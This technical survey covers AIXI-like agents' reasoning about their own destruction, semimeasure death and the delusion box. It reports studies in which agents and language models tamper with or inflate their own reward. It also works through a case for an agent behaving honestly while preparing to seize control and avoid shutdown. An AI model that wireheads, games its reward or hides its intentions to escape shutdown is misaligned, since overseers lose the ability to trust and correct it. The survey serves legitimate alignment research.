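AIμ has the same boundary as AIXI but knows the true environment. If a crushed computer means no further reward in that environment, AIμ knows this and leaves the anvil alone, even though its own computation is by definition outside the world. So the boundary alone is not enough to make an agent destroy itself. It is also not necessary for fatal errors in general, since an agent with accurate beliefs about death still leaps at p = 0.7, and the agents that Cohen and colleagues studied can represent their own destruction and still explore until it happens.

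The boundary causes a narrower failure. AIXI cannot infer from facts about its computer that its own choices can end. It could study the circuit diagram and watch a blow break an identical machine, and still have no hypothesis in which the same blow stops it from choosing. In the leap example, this kind of error can lower the threshold from 0.6 to almost zero. Wyeth's change to the agent's record of its actions may prevent the resulting behaviour while leaving the boundary in place, but the argument for this is still informal.

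If the agent's beliefs about its hardware are accurate, the remaining danger comes from traps. The agent cannot learn from a fatal experience, so it has to find out what is fatal in some other way or take the risk without knowing. This is also why the off-policy agent needs engineers to tamper with its brain before it gets near an anvil.

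## What can AIXI believe about its own death?

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a blow to its computer that stops it from choosing, but some describe an environment that stops producing percepts. Its hypothesis class contains semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They use this interpretation to prove when an agent avoids or seeks death and how its estimate changes as it survives.

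### Death as missing probability

A policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept. If the environment receives the action a_t and never returns the percept e_t, the policy has nothing to work from and the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues call this death. In an environment ν, after a history h and an action a_t, its probability is

$$L_\nu(h\,a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

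If the environment returns one percept with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is the agent's chance of dying at that step. Every pattern of risks over time has a semimeasure that matches it.

A more familiar model of death is a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided the permanent state gives a reward of 0. They start with an environment μ that has some missing probability and build a second environment, μ′, with one extra percept that signals death. This percept gives a reward of 0, has exactly the probability missing from μ, and repeats forever once it appears. All other percepts keep their probabilities, so the probabilities in μ′ sum to 1.

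A policy's value is the sum of its possible future rewards, each weighted by its probability and discount. Rewards before death have the same probability in both environments. After death, μ adds no terms to the sum, and μ′ adds only zeros. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the agent makes the same choices in both. Meulemans and colleagues similarly turn a semimeasure into a proper distribution by assigning the missing probability to a symbol outside the usual alphabet.

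The proof relies on a formula that counts every reward the agent receives before the environment ends. Hutter's older formula for an infinite lifetime counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward ε and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The older formula assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter prefer the newer formula because it makes a near-optimal AIXI easier to approximate, and they leave open whether assuming an environment can end is reasonable.

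### A reward of zero that nobody chose

The zero reward for death appears nowhere in the agent's definition, but it can determine what the agent does. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, which knows the true environment, assuming that some available action has a non-zero value. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, because death is worth 0 and another action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, AIμ chooses certain death whenever it can, because everything else is worth less than 0. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

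This is surprising because adding the same number to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choices. Leike and Hutter note that such a change is harmless if the environment is a proper probability measure. In the earlier example of the leap, the agent could stay and earn 0.6 a step for ten steps, or leap and have a probability p of earning 1 a step instead. Adding d to every reward makes staying worth 6 + 10d and leaping worth p(10 + 10d), while death remains worth 0.

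With d = 0, the agent leaps when p is above 0.6. With d = 1, it leaps only when p is above 0.8, the same threshold that a 10-point penalty for a fatal leap produced. With d = −0.5, the threshold drops to 0.2. With d = −2, staying is worth −14, landing safely is worth −10, and falling is worth 0, so the agent prefers falling to both other outcomes.

We can test this attribution by making death an explicit percept whose reward shifts with all the others, while keeping the rest of AIμ the same. Death is then worth 10d, and leaping is worth p(10 + 10d) + (1 − p)10d = 10p + 10d. Staying is still worth 6 + 10d, so the threshold is 0.6 for every d. The dependence on the reward range therefore comes from the missing probability, which is worth 0 on every scale. It doesn't require ignorance or incomputability, since AIμ knows its environment and the example needs only simple arithmetic.

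Ordinary machine learning can produce the same effect without a universal prior. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test tasks for learning algorithms, includes a world with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the task early. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Many programs that learn from demonstrations wrongly give the final state a value of zero, which biases them towards prolonging the task if the rewards they have learned are positive and towards ending it if they are negative.

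*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the implicit zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) had already proposed learning a reward for the final state too, which plays the same role as the explicit reward for death. Engineers also use survival bias deliberately. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a robot learning to move receives a constant positive reward at every step, which discourages it from ending an attempt early.

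Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, rather than improve itself towards superintelligence, and its designers would not have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger its destruction. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to die is a significant design problem. If it had no easy way to destroy itself, it might also cause harm to make people shut it down.

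### What survival teaches

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from a history that never includes its own death. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step, while a safe environment produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. The agent survives each step with probability 0.9 in the true environment and 1 in the safe one, so each step it survives multiplies the odds of the true environment against the safe one by 0.9. After 20 steps, the odds have fallen to 0.9^20, or about 0.12, of their starting value.

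If the agent began with even odds and considered only these two hypotheses, it would now give the risky one a probability of about 11% and put its chance of dying at the next step at about 1%, although the true chance is still 10%. Further percepts cannot correct this, because both hypotheses predict them in the same proportions. Only the agent's death would favour the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of a risky environment against its safe twin never rise as the history grows, and fall whenever the agent survives a real risk.

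They also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's overall estimate of its chance of dying, taken across all its hypotheses, tends to zero along its actual history. This result applies to infinite histories, and an agent that faces a constant risk of 0.1 per step has no chance of surviving forever. In that case, the figures for 20 steps are a better guide to what a survivor would believe.

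The growing confidence can be sound reasoning. If 100 agents start in the risky environment and 100 in the safe one, about 12 of the first group and all of the second are still alive after 20 steps. About 11% of the 112 survivors are therefore in the risky environment, and each survivor assigns exactly that probability to being there. The 12 badly underestimate their own danger, but nothing they have seen distinguishes them from the other 100.

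The effect doesn't depend on AIXI's universal class, incomputability or semimeasures. Two computable hypotheses are enough to produce it, and death can be an explicit percept rather than missing probability. The theorem about the odds also holds for any Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class contains both the risky environment and its safe twin.

Removing the Cartesian boundary would not by itself remove the effect either, because an embedded agent's records also contain no example of its own death. But such an agent might learn of the danger by seeing an identical machine destroyed, as in the anvil debate.

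Survival also gives the agent no evidence about dangers it has avoided. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and another sends the agent off a cliff to certain death. As long as AIXI takes only the safe action, it sees the same percepts whether or not the cliff is deadly, so the relative odds of the two hypotheses do not change. AIXI can become certain that its present behaviour will not kill it while still believing that jumping would.

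The example assumes that AIXI never jumps, which is true only if its prior gives enough weight to hypotheses in which jumping is fatal or otherwise reduces its reward.

### Does the prior take death seriously enough?

Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI does not come to expect its own death. A program that reproduces the agent's history and then halts needs an instruction for halting, which nothing in the history has required. In his view, there will always be a simpler program that produces the same history and keeps running. Adding a special symbol for death does not help, because a program that switches to outputting that symbol forever also needs an extra rule.

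Xia, Bensinger's fictional opponent, points out that a program fitting the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might well continue with 2 and then zeros forever, so an endless blank can be a simple prediction. Bensinger replies that the agent's experiences before it reaches the cliff will be a complicated mixture of rewards and punishments, not a countdown, and that every punishment so far will have ended. He compares AIXI to a person who has had a series of strange accidents with a toaster and has to judge whether making toast will end the universe.

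Xia also tries to build death into AIXI by hand. AIXI could treat the end of its horizon as death, but the programmer fixes the horizon in advance and an accident may come sooner. Engineers could instead delete every hypothesis in which rewards continue after a sign of imminent death, but they would have to list every sequence of camera images that the agent might see just before it died.

Wyeth replied in a comment on the dialogue that the history can end without the program halting. The program can loop forever without writing another percept, and AIXI's class already contains programs that do this. He agreed that the probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but saw no reason it could not be the most plausible prediction in some cases.

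The program P from the anvil argument shows how this could happen. P simulates the physics of the robot's world and reports the signals on the camera's wires. One version of P might wait for each signal and then copy it. If the wires broke, this version would wait forever and the history would end. Another version might check the wires at regular intervals and report a broken wire as a black image. Neither version needs a special rule about death, and which one is shorter depends on the machine U. Bensinger's claim that an ending always requires extra code is therefore too strong.

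However, this does not give AIXI the right idea about its computer. The first version can predict that the history will end, but it connects that end to the wires rather than to the machine that chooses the actions.

The weight a deadly hypothesis needs to deter the agent depends on what the agent expects to gain. Suppose AIXI expects 6 more points of reward, and an experiment with the anvil would add 0.01 on average if harmless. A chance of death slightly above 1 in 600 is then enough to deter it. If a hypothesis in which the anvil is deadly is nine bits longer than an otherwise equal harmless one, its relative weight is 1/512, and the agent avoids the experiment. If it is ten bits longer, its relative weight is 1/1,024, and the agent goes ahead.

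Bensinger also questions whether a halting program represents death at all. He says it describes everything ending, rather than a world that continues without the agent. An agent that only sums its own rewards would act the same way in either case because it receives no more reward, but the difference would matter to an agent with goals for the outside world.

### Missing probability as ignorance

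Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program in AIXI's mixture can get stuck in a loop while the world it models continues. They therefore propose treating the loss as ignorance, meaning that the history continues but the model gives no probabilities for what comes next.

Under this interpretation, a semimeasure stands for a whole set of ordinary probability measures, called its core. Each member of the core gives every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does, and distributes the missing probability in its own way. To evaluate a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of expected value that works even when probabilities do not add up. For a total reward f that is never negative, it is

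$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db$$

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability the semimeasure ν assigns to a total reward of at least b. Missing probability counts towards ν(f ≥ b) only if every possible continuation would reach b.

Suppose the interaction lasts one step and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The model assigns probability 1/2 to a reward of 2 and leaves the other 1/2 unassigned. The reward f is always at least 1, so ν(f ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 1. For b between 1 and 2 it is 1/2, because the reward in the unassigned half might be only 1. The integral is therefore 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, the same as if the missing half had the worst possible reward. Treating that half as death, with reward 0, would give 1/2 × 2 = 1.

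The Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value under any member of the core. An agent that maximises it is pessimistic, since it chooses the policy with the best worst case. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 at every step after the predictions stop. The agent also receives this in the permanent death state, so the two interpretations give the same value.

The death interpretation and the Choquet integral give different values in Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, the "perilous environment", where the risky action gives a reward of 2 instead of 1 but ends the interaction half the time. If the missing probability is treated as death, the risky policy is worth 2/3 and the safe one is worth 1. The Choquet integral starts from the lowest possible reward, which is 1 here, so the risky policy gets a guaranteed total of 1. The integral then adds 1/4 + 1/16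 + … = 1/3 for the chance of receiving 2 instead of 1 at each step, which brings the value to 4/3.

A third option is Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter describe it elsewhere as the most common way to turn a semimeasure into a proper measure. In the perilous environment, normalisation removes the danger entirely.

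| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of the safe policy | Value of the risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward of 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | 1 | 4/3 |
| Solomonoff normalisation | 1 | 2 |

If the missing probability reflects a real risk of death, both alternatives lead the agent to repeat an action that kills it half the time. But if it only reflects a failure to predict, treating it as death can make the agent give up a better action.

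The ignorance interpretation also helps locate the cause of the reward-range effect. Under it, adding a constant to every reward also raises the worst case, so every policy's Choquet value changes by the same amount and the agent's choice stays the same. The hypothesis class still contains semimeasures, so semimeasures cause the effect only if the agent also values the missing probability at 0. Survivors would still grow more confident, because the interpretation changes how the agent values the missing probability but not the weights of its hypotheses.

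Wyeth and Hutter also find that a program can approximate the Choquet value from below if the environment and policy together form a lower semicomputable semimeasure and the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable. With negative rewards, the usual value under the death interpretation generally lacks this computational advantage. But they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a form of normalisation with a better philosophical justification might be preferable.

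## Why does an agent rewarded through its senses choose the delusion box?

AIXI's errors about anvils and death come from its beliefs, but it can also behave badly when its beliefs are completely accurate. Its goal is to maximize a number in its percepts, and there may be easier ways to raise that number than doing what its designers wanted. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts before they reach it. They compared AIXI-like agents with four different goals and argued that three would use the box.

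### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's task takes place, and the delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The box runs a program on everything the inner environment sends out. If the inner environment produces the observation o^e_t in cycle t, the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

where d_t is the program in the box. In this notation, the observation includes the reward. The agent supplies the program itself, as each of its actions has two parts, a_t = ⟨d_t, a^e_t⟩. The first part goes to the box, and the second is an ordinary action in the inner environment, such as a movement. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

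Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 0.5 because half the floor is clean. It can raise the reward by sweeping the other half, or by sending the delusion box a program that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the camera image unchanged. In the second case, it still sees a dirty floor but receives the maximum reward.

The agent has to learn that its actions have two parts by observing how its percepts respond to them. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to consider the box's existence as probable as their argument requires.

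The box stands for any real mechanism with the same effect, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes changing the program that computes the reward from influencing the human feedback that trains it. Researchers often call such behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box a precise analogy to that experiment for agents with a reward signal.

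A badly chosen reward can cause trouble without tampering. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles. Its designers could fix this with a better reward, but that wouldn't fix the delusion box, because there the agent changes the reward after the designers' rule has produced it.

### When the box is worth using

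Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P(DB) be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward per step it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. An agent that programs the box for constant maximum reward receives 1 per step if the box exists. If there is no box, the attempt may earn nothing. An agent that makes no attempt expects r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The average values per step therefore satisfy

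$$V_{\text{use}}\ge P(DB),\qquad V_{\text{not}}\le P(DB)\,\bar r+\big(1-P(DB)\big)$$

Using the box is certainly better once the lower limit on the left exceeds the upper limit on the right:

$$P(DB)>P(DB)\,\bar r+1-P(DB)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent expects an ordinary reward of 0.5, it uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 1/1.5, or 2/3. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If it already receives the maximum reward at every step, the threshold is 1, so the agent gains nothing by using the box. But designers who always give the maximum reward can no longer use reward to guide the agent.

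The agent may start using the box well before P(DB) reaches these thresholds, because the derivation uses the assumptions least favorable to the box. It assumes that a failed attempt yields no reward and that honest work might yield the maximum reward if there is no box. If the agent instead expects r̄ from honest work whether or not the box exists, it uses the box once P(DB) exceeds r̄. For an ordinary reward of 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

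A short trial lowers the threshold much further. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and expects 0.5 per step from its work. It could try the box for one step and go back to work if the reward doesn't jump to 1. This earns 100 if the box exists and 99 × 0.5 = 49.5 if it doesn't, compared with 50 for never trying. The trial is worthwhile if P(DB) is above about 1%. With an ordinary reward of 0.9, the threshold is about 8%. As with the two buttons, the agent experiments because it has many steps left to use what it learns.

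### Agents without a reward signal

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward. Its utility is 1 when its observations first satisfy some condition and 0 at all other times, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the condition is a sequence of three camera images showing a finished tower. The agent could build the tower, which takes ten steps, or program the box to display the images. Building is worth 2^{−10}, while trying the box is worth at least P(DB) × 2^{−3}, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2^{−7}, or 1/128. In general, if the shortest satisfying sequence has length n and reaching the goal without the box takes l steps, the threshold is 2^{n−l}. The argument works only if the box is faster. If the tower also took three steps to build, the threshold would be 1, which P(DB) cannot exceed.

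The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A Solomonoff predictor makes roughly −log₂ w errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight w. The environments that contain a delusion box together have more prior weight than the true environment alone, so the agent learns that there is a box before it has worked out the rest of the world. For example, if the box environments together weigh 2^{−20} and the true one weighs 2^{−1000}, the agent makes about 20 errors before it learns of the box and about 1,000 before it learns everything else. It can avoid most of the remaining errors by programming the box to output only zeros and predicting zero every time.

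The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible by the end of its horizon. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with its history h. The box doesn't help it do this. Suppose eight equally likely environments remain, each with a box. If the agent programs the box to show zeros, all eight predict zeros, so it can't exclude any of them. If it looks at the inner environment instead, each well-chosen observation might exclude half, leaving only one after three steps. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent would not consistently use the box.

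In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments rather than proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent, for instance, covers only a version that already knows its true environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly but don't prove it.

A preference for surprising observations can also lead an agent to watch random noise instead of exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that implements AIXI-like agents in small grid worlds, includes a test with a source of random percepts next to the agent's starting position. Two knowledge-seeking agents that favour improbable percepts stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third, which valued only changes in its beliefs about the environment, ignored the noise and explored normally. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed this third agent for worlds with randomness, and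 showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) that it doesn't treat noise as information.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, yet it also chooses the delusion box. Its designers can describe a state of the world they want, but its utility still depends on images of that state, which the box can produce. The problem therefore extends to percept-based utility in general.

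However, a percept-based goal is not enough to make an agent choose the delusion box. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is also percept-based, since it depends on the history and the prior, but the agent gains nothing from percepts whose content it has chosen because it already knows what they will be. The three deluded agents, which pursue reward, prediction and a fixed goal about observations, can raise their utility with such percepts.

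### Changing the other assumptions

The delusion box leaves the Cartesian boundary intact, because it changes percepts before they reach the agent and does not alter the agent's computation. The inner environment and the box together form one computable environment, which is already in AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI can therefore represent the box correctly, whereas it has no hypothesis in which an anvil stops it from choosing. Giving AIXI a better theory of its own body would not remove the incentive to use the box, because an embedded agent that understood its own hardware but had the same reward would make the same comparison between 1 and r̄.

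Ignorance of the environment doesn't cause this failure either. AIμ knows the true environment, so if there is a box, it assigns P(DB) a value of 1. This is above 1/(2 − r̄) whenever r̄ is below 1, so AIμ uses the box without exploring first. In the anvil problem, by contrast, knowing the environment protected AIμ. Here a poor prior might even protect AIXI. If its early experience led it to expect punishment for certain actions, it might stop exploring before it discovered what the box could do.

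The threshold requires only two possibilities, box and no box. Both can be short, computable environments whose probabilities sum to one, so the threshold doesn't depend on the incomputable hypothesis class. AIXItl's ban on programs that might overestimate future reward doesn't stop the agent from choosing the box, because a forecast of high reward from the box can be accurate.

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent has a finite horizon, in which every reward up to a fixed number of steps ahead counts equally, and they say that their discussion also holds for more general computable horizons. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result for discounted rewards. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and always yields a reward of 1, while no honest action has an expected reward above some limit r_task,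 which is less than 1. Compare tampering forever with doing one honest action and then continuing as well as possible. With a discount factor of γ per step, the difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

Discounting future rewards doesn't change the agent's choice if it can use the box immediately. If the box yields 1 per step and honest work yields at most 0.9, each honest step earns at least 0.1 less, whether the agent counts only the next reward or looks thousands of steps ahead. The horizon can matter if the agent has to travel to the box first. An agent that looks six steps ahead will not set out for a box ten steps away, but it will if it happens to come close enough.

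### Would AIXI avoid drugs?

Hutter guessed that the prospect of death would keep AIXI from hacking its reward system, an act he compared to taking drugs. He gave the same reason in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). His guess conflicts with Africa and Ting's assumption that the tampering action remains available forever.

Suppose an agent can live for 1,000 steps and expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work, for a total of 500. A box that gives 1 per step but kills the agent after k steps gives a total of k. The agent avoids the box if k is below 500 and uses it if k is above, so Hutter's answer is right for a box that kills quickly. His answer also requires the agent to look far enough ahead. If it counts only the next six rewards, a death ten steps away will not deter it.

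With the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues considered, even a delusion box that would kill the agent would not deter it, because death has a value of 0 and honest work has a negative value.

The delusion box may not be fatal to a reward-seeking agent. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, their agent can still reason and receive information. It needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still watch its battery level and find a charger. It has a strong reason to do so, and they argue that it comes to behave much like an agent whose only task is to survive. The comparison with drugs fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents better, because they have to replace what they see and so blind themselves to danger.

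People might switch the agent off when they find out what it is doing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable AI would respond by hiding its intentions until it could prevent a shutdown. In the example with 1,000 steps, suppose that immediate tampering leads to a shutdown after 10 steps, for a total reward of 10. The agent could instead work honestly for 200 steps while preparing to take control, then tamper for the remaining 800. This plan earns 100 + 800 = 900 if it succeeds and 100 if people shut the agent down. Working honestly for all 1,000 steps earns 500, so the plan is better if its chance of success is above 50%. The threat of shutdown makes the agent behave well while it is unlikely to gain control, but it also gives the agent a reason to seek control over the people who could shut it down.

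Hibbard gives a different reason for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine. He cares about his health and his family now, and can foresee that the drug would make him stop caring. This reason would hold even if the drug didn't shorten his life. AIXI lacks such a reason because it has no goals beyond its percepts. To fix this, Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world.

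Hutter's later work with others treats the incentive to tamper as real. Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent to remove it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work out what its reward is meant to indicate. If people send a large reward whenever a room is tidy, the agent may conclude that the tidy room satisfied them, or that sending the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute the second interpretation, and it gives the agent an incentive to take over sending the reward.

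### Tampering by computable agents

*AIXIjs* gives an early demonstration in a grid world where one tile replaces every later reward with about 10^16, compared with an ordinary reward of 100. The agent, a computable approximation of AIXI that looks six steps ahead, first searches for the ordinary reward. Once the tile is within six steps, the agent heads straight for it, and afterwards does nothing useful because every action brings the same reward. The agent goes to the tile without having visited it before, so its model must already include the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore shows what such a planner does when it already knows about an opportunity to tamper, but not whether it would discover one.

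Africa and Ting tested language models, which differ from AIXI in many more ways. They trained two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. The training method, REINFORCE, makes outputs more likely if they lead to above-average reward. In two conditions, the reward was an external score, and in one of these the model also graded its own answer. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward, so it could get the maximum reward by giving itself full marks.

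When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external score, accuracy was about 0.20. Models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when their grades counted toward the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The effect varied by task, with inflation of only about 0.20 on film reviews. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

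These models had no universal prior or incomputable hypothesis class, and they received a separate reward for each answer rather than planning far ahead. Controlling their own reward was enough to make them inflate the grades more. But the tampering was very simple, since a model only had to write a high number where the experimenters had asked for a grade. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would find a hidden way to alter its reward.

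Trained agents may also tamper even when it brings less reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, could relieve a simulated need directly or solve a task. The total reward from relief was capped, and solving the task was optimal in every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks tested, the agents relieved the need and left the task unsolved. Ring and Orseau's argument can't explain this result, because it predicts tampering only where tampering brings more reward.

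## Does moving the goal out of the percepts remove the incentive?

The agent gains from using the delusion box because its goal depends on what reaches its senses, so an obvious repair is to define the goal on something else. The designers of a cleaning robot can define the goal on the reward signal, as in AIXI, or on the whole history, for instance by giving a utility of 1 to any history in which the camera shows a clean floor. They can also define it on the state of the world as the robot models it, so that utility depends on the probability that the floor is clean. Moving from reward to camera images doesn't help, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a goal of that kind and still uses the box. Defining the goal on the modelled world is more promising, but the agent has to build its model from percepts that the box can change, and it may have to learn its goal from them too.

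### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, computes utility in two steps. The agent first finds the single program that best explains its history h:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the history, and ρ(q) is the program's prior weight, which is larger for shorter programs. The programs can include random steps, so one program can model an unpredictable world. It also has internal states that the agent never sees directly, such as a variable for whether the kitchen floor is clean. Hibbard defines utility on these states and averages over them:

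$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The chosen model is q₀ = λ(h), and z is one possible sequence of its internal states. If a clean floor has a utility of 1 and a dirty floor has a utility of 0, and the floor is clean with probability 0.8 under the model, then the history has a utility of 0.8.

Designers write a description of the variable, and an algorithm searches the agent's model for something that matches. For the goal "John Smith is healthy", the description might include an address and photographs. Designers can't name the variable in advance because the agent has not yet learned the model that contains it. The agent learns its model during a training period under a temporary utility function, then switches to the real one.

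In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent observes a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted the variable. It can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. Part of its action is a delusion box, which can overwrite its observation. The agent leaves the box off because keeping it on would make it lose track of the variable and lower its average to 0.5.

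In this example the agent has a reason to avoid the box, because it does better when it knows the state of the world and the box destroys that knowledge. Hibbard notes that this reason is weaker in a deterministic world. Once the agent has an accurate model of such a world, it can predict everything without looking, so it places no extra value on accurate observations. It has no reason to use the box either, but a small advantage, such as saving energy, could then lead it to do so.

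Hibbard offers these examples as demonstrations and does not prove that a broad class of agents avoids delusion. The designers' description may also match nothing in the learned model, or several things. Without prior knowledge of the environment, designers can't write a description, although Hibbard argues that every other kind of goal has problems in that case too. Even designers who use a reward signal must assume that the rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do.

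In a note the following year, Hibbard added that the agent's model has to be accurate. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. A goal about the world does not protect against such mistakes.

### Two histories that look the same

Wyeth and Hutter generalised AIXI to goals without rewards partly for safety. They want to let users specify the goal, because an AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense. But a user could still specify a goal about camera images, so removing the reward does not by itself make the goal about the world rather than the percepts.

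Suppose the cleaning robot has one step left and can choose between two commands. The slow command cleans the floor with probability 0.95, and the camera then shows the true result. The fast command always produces an image of a clean floor. The robot assigns probability 0.9 to the explanation that this command drives a powerful brush that always works, and 0.1 to the explanation that it programs a delusion box to show the image while the floor stays dirty.

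Both explanations predict the same history, a fast command followed by an image of a clean floor, so observing it doesn't change their odds. Any utility function that depends only on the history assigns the same utility to the real clean floor and the fake one. The robot's choice depends on what that utility is.

| Goal and knowledge | Fast command | Slow command |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows a clean floor, robot is uncertain | 1 | 0.95 |
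| Camera shows a clean floor, robot knows there is a box | 1 | 0.95 |
| Floor is clean, robot is uncertain | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Floor is clean, robot knows there is a box | 0 | 0.95 |

The robot that cares about the image picks the fast command even when it knows about the box, while the robot that cares about the floor picks the slow one. The second robot would also benefit from inspecting the wiring first. If the inspection were free and conclusive, the robot could use the fast command when the brush is real and the slow one otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995. The first robot would gain nothing from the inspection.

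If the box had its own command, the real and fake histories would differ in one action. Wyeth and Hutter's histories include actions, so designers could write a utility function that assigns zero utility to any history containing the box command. But the designers would need to know in advance which command operates the box, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent has to learn this from experience.

The uncertain robot's value of 0.9 is also a number assigned to a history, so utility-based AIXI can have a goal about the floor, provided the resulting function is continuous. The model that produced the 0.9 connects that number to the floor. The general definition doesn't include such a model, so designers have to supply it.

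*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a similar translation, in which an agent replaces a reward it cannot perceive with its own expectation of that reward. The replacement preserves expected utility but distorts comparisons with an agent that knows the true environment. In the cleaning example, AIμ would know that the fast command operates the box, but the translated goal would still assign the result a value of 0.9. A fair comparison has to use the true value, 0, for AIμ.

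### Using reward as evidence

Describing a goal is hard when the goal is something like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn its goal from rewards. The agent assumes that a person judges the state of the world by an unknown utility function, and it treats the reward as evidence about that function. It scores each possible action a as follows:

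$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor then reports reward r. C(u | s, r) is the agent's belief, after seeing that reward, that u is the right utility function. The formula adds up the utilities of states, so the goal seems to be about the world.

This change alone does not remove the incentive. When the agent sees reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions that give s a utility of exactly r, whether or not the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent therefore assigns each action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

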